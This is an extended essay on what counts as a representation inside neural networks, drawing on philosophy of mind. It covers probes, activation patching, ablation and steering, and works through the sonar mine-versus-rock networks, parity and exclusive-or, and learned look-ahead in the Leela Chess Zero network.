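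An agent can predict future states without planning. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, discusses successor representations, which are stored predictions of the states that will follow a given state. An agent in room 2 that had these predictions could find room 8 among the rooms that soon follow a step anticlockwise, and go that way without tracing a route. It would adapt immediately to a new goal, but after the door closed its predictions would be as out of date as the table. Finding information about future rooms inside an agent is therefore not enough to show that it worked out a route.

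Closing doors is a better test than repeating the original questions, but an agent with a bigger table could still pass it. A table covering every case with at most one closed door would need 720 entries. One covering every combination of open and closed doors would need 36,864, including entries for goals that no route reaches. If an agent answers correctly for combinations that never occurred in its training, it probably isn't using a table, though it may be using some other shortcut.

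Yetman (2025) concludes in *Representation in large language models* that no behaviour is diagnostic of a representation. In Yetman's example, Maha has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she brings them home, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or turned right out of habit in a town where right turns happen to lead to the school. If she fails, she may still have had a perfect map and met roadworks.

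### Ramsey's job description challenge

Looking inside a network creates another difficulty, because almost everything between its input and its output affects the output somehow. If that were enough to make something a representation, the claim that networks contain representations would be trivial. When Ramsey was a graduate student in the 1980s, he asked how the internal nodes of connectionist networks were supposed to function as representations, and people usually shrugged and answered, "what else could they be doing?" In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he set the job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls a state a representation to explain how it serves as one within the system, not merely how it passes an effect along.

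Two driverless cars on an S-shaped track show the difference. In the first, the wall pushes a rod inwards when the car gets close, and the rod turns the steering wheel away from the wall. The second has an S-shaped groove, and as the car advances, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the front wheels to match. The rod's position varies with the distance to the wall and controls the steering, but calling the rod a relay fully describes what it does. The groove gets the car through only because its shape matches the track's, so any explanation of the car's success has to include that match.

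Ramsey concluded that the symbols in classical computational theories mostly meet the challenge because they serve as parts of a model, while the internal states in connectionist theories mostly do not meet it. Today's deep networks descend from those connectionist models. Engineers routinely call any hidden activation a representation, but by Ramsey's standard they would still have to show what job it does.

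*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* defends the view that a state tied to a single response, like the rod, can still function as a representation. The proposed test is to change the information the state carries while leaving its causal role undisturbed. If the rod moved in and out at random but still turned the wheel, the car would crash, which suggests that the rod's information about the wall matters. This dispute is less pressing for representation-hungry problems, because in the rod example the wall is present and touches the rod.

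### Conditions for a stand-in

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state of a system to represent a feature, and leaves open whether they are necessary.

- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system is able to use that information.
- **Behaviour:** using it enables robust behaviour towards the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
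- **Role:** the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Information here has its mathematical sense. The information that a state R carries about a feature z is

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is the uncertainty about the feature and H(z | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once R is known. For an agent in room 2 with eight equally likely goals, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A state that indicates only whether the goal lies clockwise or anticlockwise leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits, so it carries 1 bit of information about the goal.

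The other conditions exclude information that the system doesn't use. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a driver navigating by the map doesn't use that information. Yetman also compares these conditions with a list by the philosopher Harding, which requires that a representation be able to misrepresent. Yetman omits this requirement, arguing that a representation's accuracy doesn't determine whether using it succeeds. For example, someone who drives only on highways does well with a map that gets everything else wrong, and someone who holds an accurate map upside down reliably gets lost.

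Yetman's four conditions are easy to meet. Even Watt's governor seems to meet them all, since its arms track the engine's speed and help keep it steady under varying loads.

*Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (Gładziejewski, 2015) sets a stricter standard, also with four jointly sufficient conditions. The first is structural resemblance, which requires that relations among parts of the representation mirror relations among at least some parts of its object, and that the mechanism depend on this match to succeed. The second is action guidance, which requires some other component to use the representation, as the steering wheel uses the groove. These two conditions are not enough, because a key opens a lock only if their shapes match, yet nobody thinks a key represents a lock.

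Gładziejewski therefore adds decouplability, a representation's ability to guide action without causal contact with what it represents. The groove is weakly decouplable, because neither it nor the steering wheel touches the track, although the car as a whole does. A car that ran a miniature of itself through miniature tracks before setting off would have a strongly decouplable representation, because it could prepare for a track it had not yet reached. The last condition is error detection. A car that counted its collisions with the walls and switched grooves after too many would be detecting that its map was wrong.

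Decouplability matters most for representation-hungry problems and, like Haugeland's first condition, excludes the governor. Error detection is harder to apply to a network that answers in one forward pass, because the network gets no feedback on its answer before the pass ends. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, treat detecting an error and updating the representation as one condition, though they grant that these are separate abilities. A chess network with fixed weights may do neither while choosing a move. Nobody has shown that the condition is necessary, so such a network could still contain a stand-in, but the case for one would be weaker.

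### Reading information with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one chosen piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose a network has learned to answer the ring questions, and a researcher wants to know whether it carries information about the second room on its route. The researcher runs the network on many questions, records the activations at one layer, and labels each record with the correct second room. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels on some of the records and tests it on the others. High accuracy on the test records shows that the probe can extract the information from that layer.

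A powerful probe may itself compute the information it is meant to detect. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but in a format that needs much more processing to be usable. Similarly, a probe that could read the start and the goal from the activations could calculate the second room on its own. Researchers reduce this risk by using small probes, often linear ones that can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, and by training another probe on the input alone for comparison.

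Even a small probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Sion used a probe to look for information in a language model about routes the model had not chosen, but the probe could find the unchosen route by elimination once it had identified the chosen one. In cases matched to block this shortcut, the probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The information may still have been there, because the probe may have been too weak or applied in the wrong place.

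A probe may also detect a different property that usually accompanies the intended one. Yetman describes work by Levinstein and Herrmann, whose probes used a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, with accuracies between 72.2 and 97.3 per cent. On negated versions of the statements, the same probes were much less accurate, in some cases worse than chance. They had probably detected something that accompanied truth in the original statements.

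Most importantly, the network may not use the information that a probe reads. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained only on cases in which a language model had chosen the wrong answer recovered the right answer from the model's last layer 73.9 per cent of the time. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. In middle layers, changing the activations at those positions altered the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there.

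### Changing what is inside

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a state by replacing it with the corresponding state from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method using the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations.
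2. The researcher runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but at one chosen place overwrites the activations with the saved ones.
3. The rest of the pass continues as normal, and the researcher checks whether "Paris" has become more likely and "Rome" less.
4. The researcher repeats this for other places in the network.

The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so a shift towards "Paris" points to a place in the network that handles the landmark or what follows from it. Saving activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate information about the language. For the same reason, a search for look-ahead needs inputs whose differences matter only later. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for small changes to a chess position that alter the best move but that shallow heuristics should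 mostly ignore.

The ring allows a sharper prediction if the network also receives a list of open and closed doors. If a researcher thinks that one of the network's states stands for the door between rooms 9 and 1, replacing the "open" version of that state with the "closed" version should reverse the answers to 20 questions and leave the other 52 unchanged. A state that meant "go clockwise" would push all 72 answers the same way. The 20–52 pattern would show that the network uses a state specific to that door, but a large lookup table indexed by doors could produce the same pattern. To show that the network calculates its answers, the researcher would need evidence from states for the intermediate rooms and from combinations of doors that are new to the network.

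Patching a state from an intact run into a run on an altered input tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching an altered state into an intact run tests whether the original state was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the results can differ. Restoring one state has no effect if the answer requires two together, and damaging one has no effect if either is enough. A successful patch therefore need not identify the only mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that other pathways may be just as able to change the behaviour.

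Ablation removes a state instead of exchanging it. The researcher sets the chosen activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and measures how much performance drops. The average is usually better, because zero has no special meaning in a network and may be a value the activations never normally take. A drop in performance shows that something in the removed activations mattered, but not what, since the same activations may carry several kinds of information. Harding proposes checking that probes for other properties still work after the intervention, and Yetman adopts this remedy.

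It is also hard to interpret a result where performance doesn't drop after a component is removed. Some networks have backup components that take over when the usual ones fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Yetman compares this with a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at the same time. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, yet both were causes. Researchers can check for backups by rerunning a network on the same input and removing the components separately and together.

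Steering adds a vector, or list of numbers, to a network's activations. For the ring network, a researcher might average the activations when the door is open and subtract this from the average when it is closed. If adding the resulting vector while the door is open makes the network avoid the door, the vector is enough to change the behaviour in the predicted way. Steering can mislead when the vector is too large, because a state pushed far outside its normal range may have effects that it never has in ordinary use. Yetman describes an experiment that set a language model's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its original value, after which the model identified itself as the bridge.

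The table below lists an experiment for each condition and the expected result if the ring network contains a list of doors and uses it to trace routes.

| Condition | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Yetman) | Train a small probe and compare it with one trained on the input alone | The probe on the activations reads later rooms on the route more accurately |
| Exploitability (Yetman) | Steer the state the probe reads | The network's answer shifts to suit the new content |
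| Behaviour (Yetman) | Test combinations of closed doors that were absent from training | The answers remain correct |
| Role (Yetman) | Patch and ablate the state for one door | Patching "closed" for "open" reverses 20 answers and spares 52; ablation harms answers that depend on the door |
| Structural resemblance (Gładziejewski) | Add a false link between the states for rooms 3 and 7 | The network goes clockwise from room 2 to room 7, towards a door that does not exist |
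| Action guidance (Gładziejewski) | Patch only the connection between the state and a later component | The later component passes the change on to the answer |
| Decouplability (Gładziejewski) | Before the first move, patch the state for a later step | The first move changes |
| Error detection (Gładziejewski) | Let the agent run into a closed door that its list records as open | It corrects the list and finds another route |

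No single row is decisive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a pattern in which patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. For a representation-hungry task, the pattern should also involve something that has not happened yet or that the network must infer.

### The question of content

A network could pass every test in the table, and a radical enactivist could still deny that its states have content. *Representation and Mental Representation* (Rupert, 2018) reports Hutto and Myin's objection that naturalistic theories never assign contents that play any role as contents. Patching does not answer this objection, because the activations would have the same effects on later layers whether or not they were about anything.

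It can also be unclear what a state represents, even when its causal role is well established. Researchers have known for decades that the optic tectum, a part of the frog's brain, responds to moving dark spots and helps the frog catch prey. Baker and colleagues note that what these states represent is still in dispute. It could be flies, food or just small dark things that move.

A related difficulty is telling when a state is in error, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose the state for the door between rooms 9 and 1 sometimes becomes active when a neighbouring door closes. This could be a mistake about the first door, or the state could be correctly indicating that one of the two doors is closed. Probes and patches alone do not show which description is right.

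*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) surveys teleosemantic theories, which tie a state's content to its function, and its function to a history of evolution, development or successful use. A network's training might count as such a history if the state for the door survived because it helped reduce errors about that door. Gładziejewski suggests instead that the content is whatever conditions would make the guided action succeed. For example, a car with the wrong groove crashes because its groove suits a different track from the one it is on.

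On either theory, a state that passed the tests could be wrong about something. A radical enactivist can reply that the state would only be failing to do its job, which is different from being false. A heart that pumps badly also fails to do its job, but it doesn't misrepresent the blood.

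## Abstract properties: sonar echoes and parity

Clark and Toribio's second condition concerns abstract targets, such as the pope's belongings. In *Being There* (1997), Clark claimed that an agent must map the varied signals from such a target to a common inner state before it can reason about the target. Later processing can then use that state instead of the inputs, and the state represents the abstract property the inputs share.

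The common state would save a lot of work. Suppose an attendant looks after fifty of the pope's belongings and must apply ten rules to each, such as never selling it and locking it up at night. Linking each object to each rule takes 500 links. If all fifty objects activate one inner state, which then triggers all ten rules, 60 links are enough.

### Many causes, one effect

Degenaar and Myin argue that very different causes can converge on one effect without the effect representing any of them. Their example is a small piece of iron, which moves if someone pushes it, blows on it or holds a magnet near it. Facchin reports that Ramsey made a similar point about a car's spark plugs. How often the plugs fire depends on the positions of the pedals and on the cruise control, which are physically quite different. The plugs therefore respond to an abstract target in Clark and Toribio's sense, but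 few people would say that they represent it.

These examples show that convergence isn't enough to make something a representation. They are compatible with Clark's other claim, that an agent needs a common inner state to deal with an abstract property, and may even illustrate it, since the iron's movement and the firing rate are both common effects. They leave open what else must be true of a common state before it represents something. Degenaar and Myin allow that the state's wider role in cognition might make it a representation, but they point out that this would be a separate argument, which the variety of the inputs doesn't support.

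They also ask why abstract properties should be a special case. In Clark's account, later processing responds to the common inner state just as a simpler agent responds to a simple stimulus. If the simpler agent needs no representation, it is unclear why the other does. Clark could answer that the later processing may well be the same in both agents, but that the simpler agent responds to something in the world, whereas the other responds to an inner state that has to be kept in line with the world.

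Some targets are hard to detect because irrelevant signals drown them out, and Facchin counts these as abstract too. A female cricket, for example, has to find a male by his song amid other noise. Her body is shaped to let through only the relevant sounds for processing, and Webb built a robot in 1994 that finds its target in a similar way. This solution depends on the songs sharing a physical feature that a body can be shaped to select, so it would not help an agent looking for the pope's belongings.

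### Mines and rocks

In 1988 R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained small neural networks to tell a metal cylinder, standing in for a mine, from a roughly cylindrical rock by their sonar echoes. The documentation of their data set, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, which Scott Fahlman maintained, describes 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from the rock. The sonar emitted a chirp that rose in frequency. The echoes came from many angles spanning 90 degrees around the cylinder and 180 degrees around the rock.

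The network received each echo as 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the energy in one frequency band over a certain period. The periods were later for higher frequencies because the chirp reached them later. The network had two output units, one for metal and one for rock. In the simplest version, every input connected directly to both outputs. The other versions had a single hidden layer of 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 units. Training went through the training set 300 times.

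Gorman and Sejnowski ran two series of experiments. In the first, they divided the 208 echoes at random into 13 groups of 16, trained on 12 groups and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on every group. Some divisions gave poor results, presumably because the test group contained echoes from directions that were rare in the training groups. For the second series, they therefore grouped similar echoes into clusters and split each cluster between a training set and a test set, each with 104 echoes. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

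| Hidden units | Random split, training | Random split, test | Balanced split, training | Balanced split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 81.9 | 96.2 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 98.1 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 99.7 | 83.5 | 99.4 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 99.8 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 89.2 |

Always answering "metal" would be right 53 per cent of the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar known echo, was right 82.7 per cent of the time. Three trained people who each classified 100 of the signals scored between 88 and 97 per cent, although they may have used information in the raw sound that is missing from the 60 numbers.

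### A network with nothing in the middle

Facchin argues that the version of the network without hidden units solves a representation-hungry problem without representations. The property it must detect is abstract, because no single feature of an echo distinguishes metal from rock. Representations in neural networks are usually taken to be patterns of activity in hidden layers, and this network has none. Yet it classifies the echoes, in Facchin's words, "with a high degree of accuracy", so the echo itself must contain the information the task requires.

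That description overstates the accuracy. On the balanced split, the network without hidden units got about 28 of the 104 test echoes wrong, and the one with twelve hidden units got about 10 wrong. The gap was smaller on the random split, at 7.6 percentage points, and scores there varied widely between test groups. On both splits, the network without hidden units did much better than guessing but worse than looking up the most similar echo.

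The gap shows that hidden units helped when Gorman and Sejnowski trained the networks in this way, but it is not good evidence that the task requires them. The simplest network also did badly on the echoes it was trained on, possibly because of how it was trained. A standard counting theorem implies that a single unit with the right weights can reproduce about 96 per cent of all possible ways of sorting 104 points into two classes, if the points are scattered in sixty dimensions without any special alignment. Better weights for the training set therefore probably existed, though they might not have worked any better on new echoes.

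A more serious problem for Facchin is that the target may not be abstract for this network. Each output unit works from a weighted total of the 60 energies. The network solves the problem only if this total separates metal from rock, and in that case a single measurable quantity marks metal, even if nobody would notice it by looking at the echoes. The target therefore counts as abstract only if "abstract" means "without an obvious signature". Clark and Toribio seem to require more, since they describe the physical signs as "complex and unruly".

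Clark's argument also concerned agents that go on to reason about an abstract property, whereas this network only labels it. If engineers connected its two outputs to another layer that steered a ship, the output units would become hidden units. Their weights and activations would stay the same, but by the usual criterion their activity would now count as a representation. The network lacks a representation by that criterion because it does no further processing, so it isn't evidence that further processing could work without one.

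Facchin argues that the network's connection weights are not representations, though a representationalist might claim they are. First, the weights are fixed while the network is running, so they cannot track whether the current echo comes from metal. Second, they do not resemble what they supposedly represent. Resemblance would require a roughly one-to-one match between parts, but each weight helps the network handle many items, and handling each item involves many weights.

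The first reason is enough to answer Clark's argument, which requires an inner state that changes with the input. The second is less convincing for a network this simple. Each frequency band has one connection to the metal unit, and the weight on it determines how strongly energy in that band counts towards "metal". One could call the weights a crude description of how metal echoes differ from rock echoes, though a weight may also compensate for its neighbours, since energies in nearby bands tend to rise and fall together. Even so, the weights would describe a general regularity, not stand in for the object that produced a particular echo.

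### Why parity is different

The parity of a string of zeros and ones depends on whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones. For two bits, the task of answering 1 when the number is odd is called exclusive-or:

| First bit | Second bit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four rows are equally likely, knowing either bit alone leaves the chance of a correct guess at 50 per cent. When the first bit is 0, for example, the answer is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, and the same is true when the first bit is 1. With longer strings, someone who knows every bit but one still has an even chance, because changing the unknown bit always changes the answer.

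A network without hidden units cannot compute exclusive-or, whatever its training. Consider a threshold unit that receives bits x₁ and x₂, has weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, and outputs 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. To give the right answer in all four rows, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- For 0 and 0, b ≤ 0.
- For 1 and 1, w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.
- For 1 and 0, w₁ + b > 0.
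- For 0 and 1, w₂ + b > 0.

Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, but adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no such unit exists. The same holds for longer strings, because a unit that computed the parity of four bits would compute the exclusive-or of two of them whenever the other two were fixed at zero.

A single unit can still get three of the four rows right, or 75 per cent, for instance by answering 1 whenever at least one bit is 1. The simplest sonar network scored about the same on new echoes, so a score of that size doesn't by itself show that a network has found the intended property. The two tasks differ more clearly in whether similarity helps with classification. Similar echoes usually came from the same object, which is why the nearest-neighbour classifier did well. In parity, the most similar strings differ by one bit and always have opposite answers.

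### Recoding the input

One hidden unit is enough to solve exclusive-or if the output unit also receives the two bits directly. The hidden unit h outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is greater than zero, which happens only when both bits are 1. The output unit gives 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5 is greater than zero. The totals for the four rows are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so every answer is right. The hidden unit adds a third column to the table, and this column is informative by itself, because the correct answer is always 0 when h is 1, and is 1 in two of the three rows where h is 0.

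In *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1997) drew a general distinction from such differences. In a type-1 problem, a learner can find the relevant regularity by sampling the data as originally coded. In a type-2 problem, the regularity appears in the statistics only after the learner has systematically recoded the data. Parity is one of their examples of type 2. The sonar task looks mostly like type 1, because the similarity of the echoes reveals so much.

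Any computable transformation of the data is a possible recoding, so there are infinitely many. Clark and Thornton argue that brute-force search can't in general find the right one. Yet they think animals and people solve type-2 problems all the time, for example when they learn a language. They propose that learners first solve simpler type-1 problems and then reuse the resulting representations as the data for harder ones, though evolution might instead have supplied the right recodings in advance. They suggest that language and culture extend this strategy of reusing representations, since people inherit recodings that others have found.

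In *Constraining Solution Space to Improve Generalization*, the computer scientist John Bullinaria doubted that learners need to do this as often as Clark and Thornton supposed. He generated random weights for a network with four hidden units and kept the sets that gave the right parity for 15 of the 16 possible four-bit strings. Finding 20 such sets took 11.8 billion attempts, and all 20 gave the wrong parity for the remaining string. He then required each hidden unit to give the same weight to all four input bits. With this constraint, finding 20 sets took 16.3 million attempts, and all 20 gave the right parity for the remaining string.

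The constraint works because it makes the network's answer depend only on how many ones the string contains. If the missing string is 0011, the network has already given the right answer for 0101 and the other strings with two ones, so it must also give the right answer for 0011. Only 0000 and 1111 have no other string with the same number of ones. Bullinaria concluded that simple constraints can often achieve what Clark and Thornton attributed to recoding. If such constraints count as a way of recoding, he added, the line between the two types of problem becomes fuzzy. The constraint made a good recoding much easier to find, but the network still had to recode its input, since the proof above shows that it needed its hidden units.

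### Whether a recoding is a stand-in

The hidden unit h would pass several tests researchers use to identify representations. It carries information about whether both bits are 1, and the output unit uses that information. Removing h makes the network output 1 for the string 11, and switching it on for the string 10 changes the output from 1 to 0. Someone who thinks of representations as trackers could reasonably count h as a representation.

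But h tracks whether both bits are 1, and oddness first appears in the output. Clark expected an inner state that represented the abstract property itself, and this network reaches the right answer without one. Vinter and Perruchet (1997) objected to Clark and Thornton on related grounds. Research on implicit learning, in which people pick up patterns without being told about them, suggests that simple statistical learning can produce well-adapted behaviour in complex situations. They therefore distinguished the representations that emerge from such learning from knowledge of the abstract function that defines a type-2 problem. Bullinaria's first 20 networks illustrate the difference, since they were right about 15 strings but had not learned parity.

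A staircase light with a switch at each end also computes exclusive-or. Flipping either switch always changes whether the light is on, and the two arrangements that turn it on have no more in common physically than the two that turn it off. An electrician can explain it completely by tracing the current through the wires, and would add nothing by saying that a wire represents the oddness of the switches. Ordinary mechanisms can therefore do recoding, just as van Gelder said they can regulate an engine. *Why computation need not be traded only for internal representation* (1997), another commentary on Clark and Thornton, reached the compatible conclusion that an anti-representationalist could accept their wider proposal, because some of the strategies they describe for saving computation involve no representations and others rely on external ones such as cultural artefacts.

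Recoding its input is thus not enough to make a hidden unit a stand-in. Like the governor's arms, h responds only to its current input. The case for calling a unit a stand-in would be stronger if it responded to metal from directions missing from its training and if several other parts of the system used it for different purposes. It would be stronger still if the unit kept its value after the echo had faded. A ship that turned away from a mine half a minute after the last echo would need some such lasting state, but by then the mine would be an absent target as well as an abstract one.

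## Looking ahead in chess: Leela Chess Zero

Chess players often choose a move because of another move they intend to make later. A player might give up a knight so that a rook can deliver checkmate on the following turn. When the player moves the knight, the rook's move is an absent target, because it lies in the future and the opponent's reply may prevent it. The square where the rook would land is in view, but it looks like any other empty square.

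Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network's policy head gives each legal move a probability, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw or a loss. The search program tries promising moves, feeds the resulting positions into the network, and uses the new estimates to decide which lines to explore further. The network therefore receives positions from several moves ahead as input, and the look-ahead follows a procedure that people designed. Jenner and colleagues removed the search program to find out whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself. They gave the network one position at a time and studied the probabilities the policy head produced in a single forward pass.

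Without search, a Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess, a chess website. That is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players. The policy head was trained on games that an earlier version played with search, and it learned to favour the moves that the search had explored most. It therefore learned to reproduce in one pass the results of a procedure that looks ahead. It could have done so by learning some of the procedure, or by learning what kinds of position usually lead the procedure to a given move.

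### One position per square

The network (Leela from here on) is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the 64 squares, just as a language model has one for each token of text. Researchers can therefore examine or change the activations for a single square, such as h4, at any layer.

Each layer has two stages. First, 24 attention heads move information between squares. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight that sets how much information passes from one to the other. Second, a feed-forward stage processes each square separately. After the last layer, the policy head scores a move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it moves to. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

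The original network received the previous seven positions along with the current one. The researchers retrained it slightly to work from the current position alone, and it played as well as before.

### A knight on g6

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning move and a known best continuation at least three moves long, where each player's turn counts as one move. The solver plays the first and third moves, and the opponent plays the second. The researchers kept only the puzzles that passed three filters.

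- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave no more than 10 per cent probability to any of the player's correct moves.
- Leela gave at least 50 per cent to each of them.
- The weaker network gave at least 50 per cent to the opponent's best reply, which suggests that the reply was easy to predict.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent. In one of them, Black's king stands in the corner on h8 with a pawn in front of it on h7. White moves a knight to g6, giving check, and Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn. The capture moves the pawn off the h-file, the king's column, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and deliver checkmate. A player who judged the first move by counting pieces would think it simply lost a knight.

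The researchers used activation patching to find out where Leela stored information about such continuations. They needed a second version of each position in which the winning move no longer worked, for a reason that a simple heuristic would miss. A program generated hundreds of candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but hardly affected the weaker network. In the example, the altered square was h6, which lies between h4 and the king, so anything standing there blocks the rook. The knight can still go to g6 and the pawn can still take it, so the change matters only when the rook moves.

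### The square where the rook will land

The researchers ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the probability of all other moves combined.

In the early layers, patching mattered most on the altered square, h6 in the example, as expected, because the two inputs differed there. In the last layers it mattered most on g6, where the knight lands, because the policy head computes the score of the knight's move partly from that square. In the middle layers, the third move's target square, h4, became important. Over all the puzzles, patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

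For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. These effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. This comparison is demanding because it sets a square chosen in advance against whichever of about sixty others had the largest effect.

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, seemed to carry the information from the later move to the earlier one. Patching this head's output had a much larger average effect than patching any other head's. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights let information pass from the third move's target square to the first's (h4 to g6 in the example). Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero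 had a much smaller effect. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", although this all happens within one pass of the network.

Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that mostly link squares a knight's move apart, and similar sets of 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would land there. If the third move would put a rook on h4, they blocked the rook heads but left the link to the rook's starting square intact, so the network could still register the move itself. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, made little difference.

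Finally, the researchers trained a probe to identify the third move's target square from Leela's activations, given the first move's target square. Using activations taken after layer 12, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time on puzzles it had not seen. A probe on a network with the same design but random weights was right 15 per cent of the time, so the probe on Leela was not just working out the answer from a scrambled copy of the board. Training a probe directly on the board would also have been a useful comparison.

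### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

The filters make look-ahead easier to find if it exists. Jenner, the lead author, wrote in a post about the project that early experiments on a broader set of puzzles gave noisy results, and that the results became cleaner once the team discarded puzzles the weaker network could solve. The team did not tune the exact thresholds to results from inside the network, but the filters still limit how widely the findings apply. Puzzles are already unusual positions, and the experiments used one in forty of them. Jenner added that the mechanisms seemed "much less prevalent in random states", and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

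The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured the piece there. When the two squares differed, most of the effects were weaker, and the single weight in the twelfth head mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. That head may specialise in sacrifices.

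The weaker network's failure on a puzzle is also imperfect evidence that the puzzle needs look-ahead. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it can store many more patterns as well as carry out longer computations. A hard puzzle that only Leela solves could still be solvable by a heuristic too complex for the weaker network to learn.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they claimed that the network looks ahead, not that it searches, which would involve comparing several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network on longer lines and on positions with two good moves.

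Information about the fifth and seventh moves in the line, the player's third and fourth turns, also affected the first move, though less than information about the third move did. By the seventh move, a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz found that the effects depended on the pattern of squares in the line. They were strongest when the opponent had just captured the piece the player last moved and the player's next move went to a different square. The pattern mattered similarly whether it began at the first or third move, but the evidence for later moves was less clear. The twelfth head in layer 12 also carried information from the fifth move's square to the first move's square in such cases. This head was more important when the line ended in checkmate, and another head in the same layer was more important in other lines.

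The network reuses one mechanism at different depths, which we would expect from a general procedure and which would be odd if it had memorised each combination separately. But it also handles checkmates and captures very differently, which we would expect less from a general procedure.

Probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect on Leela's choice. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for the second move and suggested that the opponent's reply might be too obvious to matter. A human player calculating a line normally has to work out the reply before knowing whether the next move is possible. Leela may do this in some way that patching a single square does not disturb, or it may reach the third move without a separate step for the second.

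To test whether Leela compares rival moves, Cruz searched about four million puzzles and found 609 in which the network assigned at least 30 per cent probability to each of two first moves and predicted with high confidence how each line would continue. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the other line's first move more likely, so information about later moves in both lines was affecting the choice. This is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines internally, because the probabilities must add up to one and lowering one leading move's probability automatically raises its rival's.

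### Solutions that disappear

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many puzzles in which Leela's activations contained the winning line but Leela did not play the winning move. They used the logit lens, which shows what move a network would choose if its computation stopped at a given layer. To apply it, they switched off everything that later layers would add and passed the activations to the policy head.

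The moves chosen in this way improved with depth, especially in the last few layers. But in some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer and a worse move replaced it by the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to find every later move in the winning line once the earlier moves had been played, to ensure that the network could at least handle each step.

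They then repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Probes identified it with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In one checkmate puzzle, cutting the single link in the twelfth head reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The information about the later move therefore still supported the correct first move, even though the network preferred another move.

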